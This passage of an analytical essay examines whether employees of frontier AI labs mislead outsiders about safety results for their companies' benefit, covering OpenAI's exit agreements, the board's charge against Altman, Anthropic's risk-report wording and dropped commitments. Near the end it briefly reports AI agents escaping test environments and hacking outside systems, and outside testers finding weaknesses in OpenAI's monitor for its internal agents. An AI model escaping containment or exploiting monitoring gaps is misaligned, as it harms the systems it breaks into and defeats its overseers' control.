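- "The model failed one of its ten biological tests, and we are withholding the details." This is also secrecy, and it tells people what they most need to know.
- "The model passed nine biological tests." This is true but deceptive, because readers will assume that there were only nine. The valve engineer's report misleads her customer in the same way.
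- "The model passed all its biological tests." This is a lie.

What counts as deception also depends on the audience. The public doesn't need to know which virus was involved, but a regulator who has asked for every result needs the full record, which the lab can send through a secure channel. Keeping the virus's identity from the public therefore doesn't justify misleading the regulator.

The hardest cases are those in which admitting a failure is dangerous. If a lab announces that its safeguards failed a certain test, attackers may exploit the weakness before anyone can fix it. The lab could make it a policy never to comment on individual security tests, so that its silence reveals nothing. But the policy has to cover good results too, because if the lab announces every pass, people will take its silence to mean that there were no failures. The lab should also tell someone outside the company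 about a failure immediately, and the public once the weakness is fixed, because otherwise a temporary delay can easily become permanent.

The same line applies to individual employees. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval before publishing anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He described this arrangement publicly, so readers can allow for it. He also expects some informal social pressure, which is harder for readers to allow for because they can't see what he decides not to write.

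## Whether AI labs have the conditions that predict such wrongdoing

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures identification or UPB among the staff of a frontier AI lab, so we can't say whether people at OpenAI or Anthropic are more attached to their employer than Payne's civil engineers were, or more willing to deceive for it. The available evidence is journalism, testimony from former employees, and what the companies say about themselves.

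Some research comes close to measuring these conditions. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is surveying employees of six labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, about how their companies handle risk and what happens to concerns that employees raise. It has promised a report. Other projects look only at company policy. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), researchers asked the companies themselves 16 questions about whistleblowing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI, Elon Musk's lab, 75 percent for its "speak-up culture" because xAI's published framework promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. But employees devoted to their company may never use even a good reporting line.

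Journalism has its own bias, since people with a grievance are more likely to call a reporter, while spokespeople want to make their company look good. Reporters also gave Anthropic special attention in 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. If there is more evidence of devotion at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind, that may be partly because more people looked for it.

### Identification with the lab

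The most detailed reports of strong identification concern Anthropic. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company for a November 2026 article, which is quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). According to the article, employees call themselves "Ants" and get to feel that they are working with the smartest people on the world's most urgent problems. Anthropic screened recruits with a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs, and one of its hiring managers texted an unsuccessful candidate that this was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". In *The Cult of Anthropic*, Palazzolo writes that its workforce is perhaps the most ideologically devoted of any model developer's.

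Anthropic also retains most of its new hires, though this may have little to do with devotion to the company. Fortune (2025) cited a report that found Anthropic had retained 80 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. DeepMind's rate is almost as high as Anthropic's, without similar reports of a devoted workforce.

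Many Anthropic employees have had little time to become attached to the company. It grew from about 2,500 employees in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026) to more than 5,000 by late November (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), so at least half of them have worked there for less than ten months. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

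In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board brought him back. Their loyalty may have been to Altman or to one another, since people who identify with an organization don't usually threaten to leave it en masse. News reports at the time also described a pending sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, so many employees had money at stake.

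Researchers also move between labs often, which is evidence against overidentification. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic in July 2026. Top researchers say that, besides pay, they want computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own approach. Someone who moves for those reasons probably identifies more with the research than with their employer.

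### Rivalry

All three labs have rivals. In the experiments by Hildreth and colleagues, loyal people cheated more when someone stressed the competition, so it matters how often lab employees hear about their rivals and in what terms.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in part because they distrusted its leaders. Zhao Ying's article for a Chinese financial news site, *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*, cites a person often in contact with them at the time, who said that fear of Altman held the group together and became a rallying cry. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* adds that personal slights and power struggles contributed to the split.

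The attitude seems to have lasted. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future because he thought people under pressure to race have to cut corners.

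Anthropic also expressed this view in public, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place" after AI companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. Its critic Nathan Calvin held the remark against it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei conceded Anthropic could have handled this better. An employee who takes the slogan literally will see any delay as dangerous in itself, including the delay caused by reporting a failed test.

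OpenAI is under similar pressure. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training a more powerful model on August 28, the same summer that both companies paused some of their work to investigate models that had broken out of test environments.

Even so, rivalry between the companies doesn't always make their employees hostile to one another. The labs invest in one another and buy one another's services. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,100 people who work at frontier companies signed an open letter calling on the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. People who thought only about beating their rivals would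 probably not have signed it with them. Google employees have signed joint letters too, but there is little reporting on how Google DeepMind's managers talk about the competition.

### The influence of leaders

Amodei told an interviewer in February 2026 that he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture. He writes essays and long memos for the staff and speaks to them twice a month in talks jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests". According to the Washington Post, employees treat several of his beliefs as obvious: that AI will inevitably supersede humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude, the company's model, might be conscious. Zhao reports that a major investor privately described him as more of a religious leader than a chief executive. He and the six other founders also control 50.1 percent of the votes at the newly listed company,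 according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026).

Amodei therefore probably has an unusually strong influence on his staff, but we don't know whether he makes them more or less likely to commit UPB. In Wang and Li's surveys, admired supervisors had both effects at once. None of these accounts describes Amodei encouraging anyone to mislead outsiders, and some of his public statements ought to discourage blind loyalty. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warns against "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". In his reply to Calvin, he wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. UPB depends more on how he and his managers treat an employee who reports a failed test the week before a launch, which the published accounts of his talks don't cover.

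At OpenAI, the researchers seem to influence the executives as well. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped his plan to give a further $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers publicly criticized the group. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

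### Belief in the mission

A former Anthropic employee who left in 2026 told the Washington Post that people there think "We're going to put on our capes" and be the responsible ones, and that because the company gains power responsibly, "it's responsible to acquire more power". This reasoning is circular, and it would excuse almost anything that helped Anthropic grow. The Post also describes staff who seem to idealize all three things that de Bruin Cardoso and colleagues studied in charities: the mission, the organization's morals and its people. But the former employee's colleagues might describe their own reasoning differently.

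Outsiders make the same accusation. In *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argues that a company with a "virtuous" mission "can rationalize all types of behaviors", and he accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation that would hurt its competitors. Brad Carson, a former congressman, replies that most of Amodei's critics envy his success. Neither man is neutral. Gurley invests in technology companies but not in Anthropic, and Carson runs a political nonprofit that Anthropic backs. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan in November that the company remains true to its vision and has tried to show that it is possible "to build AI carefully and succeed commercially".

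Anthropic tries to hire people who put the mission ahead of money. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another wrote online that they admitted they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". An ambitious applicant can easily guess which answer the interviewer wants, so the question may not screen out many people who care mainly about money.

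If the question works, it selects people who would let the company fail for the sake of humanity. They should be less likely than others to hide a failed test just to protect the share price. But an employee convinced that Anthropic's success protects humanity might hide the test for that reason, and the question would not screen her out. A better question would be whether the candidate would report a result she thought outsiders were sure to misread.

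Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, Anthropic's employees have a stronger excuse for wrongdoing than OpenAI's, who would need a different one. But he had spent only four months of his three years at the two labs at Anthropic, so he knew OpenAI much better.

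Fear of catastrophe can also make people more careful. A tester who believes a dangerous model could kill everyone has a strong reason to report a failure. As with the engineer and the water treatment plants, her choice depends on whether she thinks first of the rival that might win or of the model she is testing.

### Shares and public listings

The evidence for personal gain is much firmer because it doesn't depend on anyone's account of what employees feel. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 and closed that day worth about $1.76 trillion, though its value soon fell toward $1 trillion. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) described the possible gains for employees in August, before the listing. OpenAI is also preparing to list. Curi reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed pay packages into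 the hundreds of millions of dollars.

Share ownership makes the prosocial and self-interest accounts nearly impossible to tell apart. Suppose a safety tester owns $5 million of shares in a lab worth $1 trillion, and reporting a failed test would delay a model and lower the share price by 1 percent. She would lose $50,000, and the shareholders as a group would lose $10 billion. Hiding the result would help the company, her colleagues and herself, and a questionnaire could not easily establish whom she meant to help.

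Owning shares doesn't always give an employee a financial reason to hide a failure. If there is a 10 percent chance that the failure will come out later and cut the share price by 20 percent, hiding it costs her 2 percent on average, or $100,000. She would then do better to report it if she plans to keep her shares, but to hide it if she can sell them before anyone finds out. These numbers are invented, but how soon employees can sell probably matters as much as how much they own.

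Her colleagues' shares matter too, because they all lose money if she speaks up. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses this problem for outside reviewers, who depend on employees to tell them when a company breaks its own safety rules. Employees may censor themselves, a risk the paper emphasizes most where releasing a model or raising the company's market value acts as a collective reward. A public listing provides this kind of reward, and staff can check its size every day.

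There is also evidence that money isn't employees' only motive. Amodei said in 2025 that many of his employees had turned down lucrative offers from Meta (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million payout*). They may have stayed out of devotion, but they also gained financially, since Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to more than $1 trillion in November. Amodei has pledged to give away 80 percent of his wealth, although Huxiu notes that the founders' pledge is revocable. A source told Axios that he has also questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

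In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money for the sake of safety, such as supporting a California AI law and putting strong biological safeguards on its models. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks circumstances forced several of the decisions. Axios is more doubtful. For example, Anthropic lost government contracts after it refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its technology, but its Claude app then rose to first place in the American app stores.

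Google DeepMind's staff work for a company that has been public since 2004 and earns most of its money from other products. The value of their shares probably depends less on any single model, which would weaken this motive but not remove it.

The table gives a rough judgment of how far each condition is present.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Probably strong among early staff, unclear among the many recent hires | Mixed; the 2023 letter may reflect loyalty to Altman or the value of shares | Little evidence |
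| Rivalry | Strong | Strong | Present, but little is known about what staff hear |
| Leaders' influence | Strong, direction unknown | Moderate; researchers also sway executives | Little evidence |
| Moral mission | Strong | Perhaps weaker, on one former employee's word | Little evidence |
| Personal gain | Very strong | Very strong | Present, probably weaker |

### Loyalty to the cause against the employer

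Coxon's resignation is the best-known case of an employee whose belief in the danger of AI turned him against the companies building it. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and more than 100 million people saw the post within days. Financial self-interest is a poor explanation for what he did. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any of them would have vested, and he still owns shares in OpenAI, which he criticized just as sharply.

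The case is weaker evidence about how attachment affects people, because four months is a short time to become attached to an employer. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*), but it had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

More unusually, three safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right about what the staff believe, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

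Agreeing about the danger may not have taken much courage. Saying that AI is dangerous is much easier than saying that one's own team left a result out of a report. Amodei himself wrote in a 2022 memo that there was a 20 to 30 percent chance of AI destroying or permanently stunting humanity, and Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" in its prospectus, so an employee who repeats this is following the company's line. Hubinger went further when he added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, but that is a judgment about the whole field's progress as much as about his employer.

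More specific criticism came in November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

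### Healthy dissent, or the departure of those who object

These cases show that many people at the labs have kept their own judgment, which people who overidentify lose. Some of the dissent appears to have worked, as with Brockman's donation, although Curi notes that executives were also responding to a political backlash and a series of safety incidents.

The people who dissent in public are mostly elite researchers, who risk little because their skills are so scarce that a rival would quickly hire them. A contractor who runs safety tests, or a manager who edits the reports for regulators, has much less protection. The *Post*'s sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which it said broke the "deep level of trust" needed to keep systems safe. Nothing in Curi's account suggests that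 they were fired for dissenting, but the firings may still have made colleagues who were thinking of speaking up more cautious.

Worried people have also been leaving AI labs for years. Seven of them left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left at about the same time. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described a wider series of warnings and protest resignations at the time.

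Even moderate differences in departure rates can change a workforce quickly. Suppose that 10 of every 100 employees would object to a misleading safety report. If 30 percent of the objectors and 10 percent of everyone else leave each year, about 3 of the 10 objectors and 66 of the other 90 employees remain after three years. The share of objectors has fallen from 10 percent to 5 percent without anyone changing their mind or being fired. Anand described this process, in which the people most likely to object are also the most likely to leave.

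New hires could reverse this or make it worse, and they probably matter more than departures at Anthropic because they make up at least half the staff. The company may have more objectors than it had a year ago if its culture interview selects people who would speak up, but fewer if it selects people who are just good at culture interviews.

Public resignations can't settle the question because they show who left but almost nothing about who stayed. It would help to know whether employees who raise objections are later promoted, and whether the teams that Leike and Coxon left raised fewer objections afterward. AIWI's survey may help show how safe employees feel objecting, but finding out whether objectors are disappearing would require surveying the same employees more than once and following up with those who quit.

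## Whether known lapses in candor and safety at AI labs fit the pattern

Until someone surveys lab employees over several years, we have to judge their conduct mostly from incidents that became public. Four cases look most like UPB: OpenAI's exit agreements, its board's charge against Sam Altman, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and the changes to Anthropic's safety commitments. For each, we can ask whether someone broke an ethical norm, whether they did so deliberately, whether they meant to benefit the organization, and whether there is evidence that identification or belief in the mission drove them. An act counts as UPB only if the answer to the first three questions is yes. The fourth is about causes, and an act can be UPB even if identification played no part in it.

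These cases can't show how common lapses are, because we know of them only through leaks, a dismissal, a lawsuit and an outside evaluation. They also mostly show what a company did, while the research on UPB is about what individuals do and why.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it, according to Piper's account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. A separation letter gave them 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep the equity, but in two cases Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days.

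OpenAI's exit agreements were clearly unethical. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called threatening to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". The agreements also harmed the public, because people who leave a lab over safety concerns are among the few who can explain what is wrong with it, and OpenAI was making them choose between speaking out and keeping their savings.

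Altman apologized, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he "did not know this was happening" but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and took the blame for the delay. OpenAI then dropped the terms from its standard paperwork and told former employees that it would not enforce them.

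Leaked documents made this account harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that contained the equity condition. In April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation papers for the holding company that manages employees' equity. The papers gave the company sweeping power to claw that equity back. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* takes the documents to suggest that Altman did know. But chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, and his signature doesn't show that he knew how his staff were using that power. Someone must have written the condition deliberately, since a threat to cancel people's equity doesn't get into a contract by accident, but we don't know whether Altman intended it.

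It was also plainly meant to benefit OpenAI, which gained the silence of its best-informed critics. However, no published evidence shows that the people who drafted the terms were especially devoted to OpenAI or thought that humanity's safety required silence. Some of those involved may not have been committing UPB, because Umphress and Bingham's definition excludes acts that are part of a job description, such as an HR employee sending out the standard letter.

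The best rival explanation, which Anthropic's history supports, is ordinary corporate lawyering that went too far. In 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, though he said it had never tied them to vested equity. He also said the wording had been unclear, which some former employees disputed. If labs with reputations as different as OpenAI's and Anthropic's both used these terms, we don't need unusual devotion to explain them. McCandlish said Anthropic was removing the terms because they conflicted with its mission, so belief in the mission may have made the company more candid in this instance, at least after OpenAI's embarrassment had drawn attention to the practice.

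### The board's charge against Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, and he returned within days.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied outright. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman gave it inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, and that he failed to tell it he owned the company's startup fund.

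In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, another of those directors, discussed a 52-page memo he had written for the board's independent members. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever was under oath, but he had taken much of the memo's material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and had not checked all of it with the other people involved. His testimony is therefore good evidence that senior colleagues distrusted Altman, but weaker evidence that each accusation is true.

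OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024, the company reported that the firm had found a breakdown of trust but concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. According to the company's summary, the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Because OpenAI published only a summary of the review, outsiders can't see how WilmerHale weighed the specific accusations. The courts are also unlikely to settle whether Altman misled his directors, since Musk's suit is about whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose as a nonprofit.

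Even if Toner is right, it isn't obvious that Altman was acting for the organization, because the board was the body legally responsible for it. A chief executive who withholds information from directors might still sincerely think he is protecting the company from people who would slow it down. Altman said in March 2024 that he had believed a former board member was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the situation with more grace. That self-reported belief is the closest thing on record to a pro-organizational motive.

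If the charge is true, the best rival explanation is that he kept the directors uninformed to protect his control of the company. Money is a less likely motive, because he told the Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. If the charge is false or exaggerated, personal conflict and poor communication would explain most of what we know. Even an employer with access to everyone's messages can't easily tell these possibilities apart, and outsiders have only a few of those messages.

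### Anthropic's August risk report

The third case involves much smaller differences in wording, but we know more about it. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in a 186-page report on the risks of its models that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a discussion of the report, quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

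METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that version with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

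METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

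The public wording was less candid than the private wording. Readers would have learned that Anthropic thought it was below the threshold, but not that it couldn't rule out being above it. 1.97 is only 1.5 percent short of 2, a difference too small to measure in something as vague as the speed of research. For comparison, METR's benchmark estimate for the period since October 2025 was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. We don't know whether the person at Anthropic who chose the public wording wanted to reassure readers or was just reporting the central estimate.

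An honest misjudgment is a serious rival explanation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the overall rate is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. On that rough calculation, Anthropic could have been below the threshold of two even in October, depending on exactly what the threshold counts. Outside experts had also guessed low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

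Anthropic's previous report, from February, also contained mistakes. METR (2026) found in May that the report's evidence was inadequate to show that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR agreed with that conclusion on other grounds. In summarizing a staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. That error made the risk look smaller, as did the August wording. Two errors are too few to distinguish carelessness from bias, but carelessness would be harder to believe if a third and fourth pointed the same way.

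Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the research threshold among the parts of the safety policy changed since the last report. Changing a threshold shortly before measuring against it invites suspicion, though a company can do this to make the test clearer or stricter.

It isn't obvious what Anthropic stood to gain. Staying below its own warning threshold may have spared it some awkward questions three months before it sold shares to the public. But investors might have welcomed the news that AI had doubled the speed of its research. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold after all, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

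### What Anthropic withheld from METR's readers

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) raises a further question about candor. Anthropic gave METR's staff more than eleven weeks of access to internal data and researchers, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached any conclusion about that split, and Bot Mutiny gives no reason for the change.

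Anthropic explained the redactions in a letter to a committee of the British Parliament, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. She said the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

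The argument about other developers comes closer than anything else in this case to showing that belief in the mission played a part. An employee who thinks that faster AI progress endangers everyone has a sincere reason to keep quiet about how to achieve it. But she would have to keep quiet about the same things if she only wanted to stay ahead of OpenAI, so the redactions don't show which reason mattered more.

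The omissions are secrecy rather than deception, because METR was free to tell readers that something was missing and whether its findings depended on it. White's refusal to show the committee the full version is harder to defend, because lawmakers could have read it in confidence, with much less risk of helping rivals.

METR has its own interests. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies by criticizing redactions. That would be a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic, which makes the criticism it did make more believable.

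### Anthropic's safety commitments

The critic Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that its models are safe enough. The commitment was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and the company dropped it in the third version. Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. These are two of the nine complaints Mowshowitz lists. Four others, including designing its own chips and signing deals for $500 billion of computing power, are business decisions that might be unwise but don't in themselves break a promise.

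Amodei defended the changes to both documents as necessary for flexibility. When the new policy came out in February 2026, Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors pushed ahead.

An older complaint concerns whether Anthropic would push the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly understood Amodei to have committed the company not to do so. The writer Gwern Branwen said he got much the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. Anthropic's models have since led the field more than once. Some of its employees replied that staying behind the frontier had been a priority at the time but never an explicit policy. Without a written commitment, we can't tell whether Amodei broke a promise, changed his mind, or let people infer more than he had said.

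Reasonable people can disagree about whether the changes to the written policy broke an ethical norm in the circumstances. A company can change its policies, and Anthropic made this change in public. But some people had relied on the old version. An engineer may have turned down other jobs because Anthropic had promised to stop if necessary, and a lawmaker may have thought a binding rule less urgent. A promise to stop is valuable mainly when stopping would hurt the company. If the company can withdraw it as soon as rivals get close, people shouldn't have trusted it much in the first place. This looks more like a failure to be reliable than a lapse in candor.

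The decision was deliberate, and it benefited Anthropic by removing a constraint that its rivals didn't have. It is also the clearest example of mission reasoning in the four cases. Kaplan's explanation follows the familiar argument that a careful lab does more good by keeping up than by dropping out. People who believe this can withdraw almost any burdensome commitment without guilt, because they think honoring it would help someone less careful.

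Commercial pressure explains the change just as well. Nolan reports that prominent people in AI safety broke with Anthropic in the months before it went public. One of them, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. If Anthropic had cared only about its share price, it would have had strong reason to drop the commitment and give Kaplan's explanation.

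### Disclosures that cost something

In August, Anthropic published some information that a company hiding whatever might embarrass it would have withheld. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in a report that the filters had not covered its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and revealed an unreleased model that it had no plans to sell.

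Anthropic's disclosure of the gap in the filters is probably the best evidence of candor in the record, because outsiders might not have found out otherwise. The gap was a serious safety lapse, but nothing suggests that anyone left the filters off on purpose to help the company, so it is closer to error than to UPB. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic revealed alarming things "that it did not have to disclose", but that this reassures him only if the company isn't silently leaving out the worst. That caveat is fair, since an employee can withhold one result from an otherwise candid report.

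Anthropic's redactions also suggest that it was not mainly hiding embarrassing facts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the section on models that might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it redacted nothing. It redacted heavily when METR wrote about how fast Anthropic's research was going. We might expect the opposite from a company mainly trying to avoid embarrassment, because a dangerous model is more embarrassing than a fast research team. However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report, so they had seen less that could be secret.

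Reports of break-ins are weaker evidence of candor. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside systems. The hacked organization may notice a break-in and announce it first, so disclosure can be the safer choice even for a company that would rather say nothing. Outside scrutiny followed in at least one case, when METR published an investigation of the agents' behavior in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

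Anthropic also played down what its agents had done. In a letter to Congress, it attributed the incidents to a "misconfiguration" and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Whoever wrote the letter may have been making excuses for the company or may have believed an early, incomplete explanation. Either way, the company disclosed the incidents but was too quick to say they weren't alarming.

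OpenAI has also let critics test its safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and they found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. People determined to protect the company's image would probably not invite outsiders to look for weaknesses and let them publish the results. But the testing also has a practical benefit for OpenAI, because a company that runs thousands of agents needs to know when they misbehave.

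### The delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

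This restraint was risky for a company that had been public for eleven days, since even a short delay can lose a lab its lead. It counts against the idea that Anthropic's staff will always put staying ahead first. But it seems to have made the world only slightly safer. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

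Anthropic has benefited from its restraint too. In the December 4 letter refusing Parliament the unredacted assessment, White mentioned the "voluntary steps" the company had begun taking toward Amodei's principles for AI safety laws. Such restraint can reassure lawmakers, recruits and nervous employees, and their goodwill may be worth six weeks. A purely self-interested company might therefore have done the same.

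Still, a benefit to the company doesn't prove that the benefit was the motive. If it did, no lab could show good faith, because we would attribute both its concessions and its refusals to self-interest. A more informative test would come if the security work isn't finished in January and a rival has just released a better model. If Anthropic extended the delay then, it would be much harder to explain the decision as good publicity.

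The table sets the four cases against the four questions. "Unknown" means that the public evidence doesn't settle the answer.

| Case | Norm broken? | Deliberate? | Meant to benefit the organization? | Driven by identification or mission belief? | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
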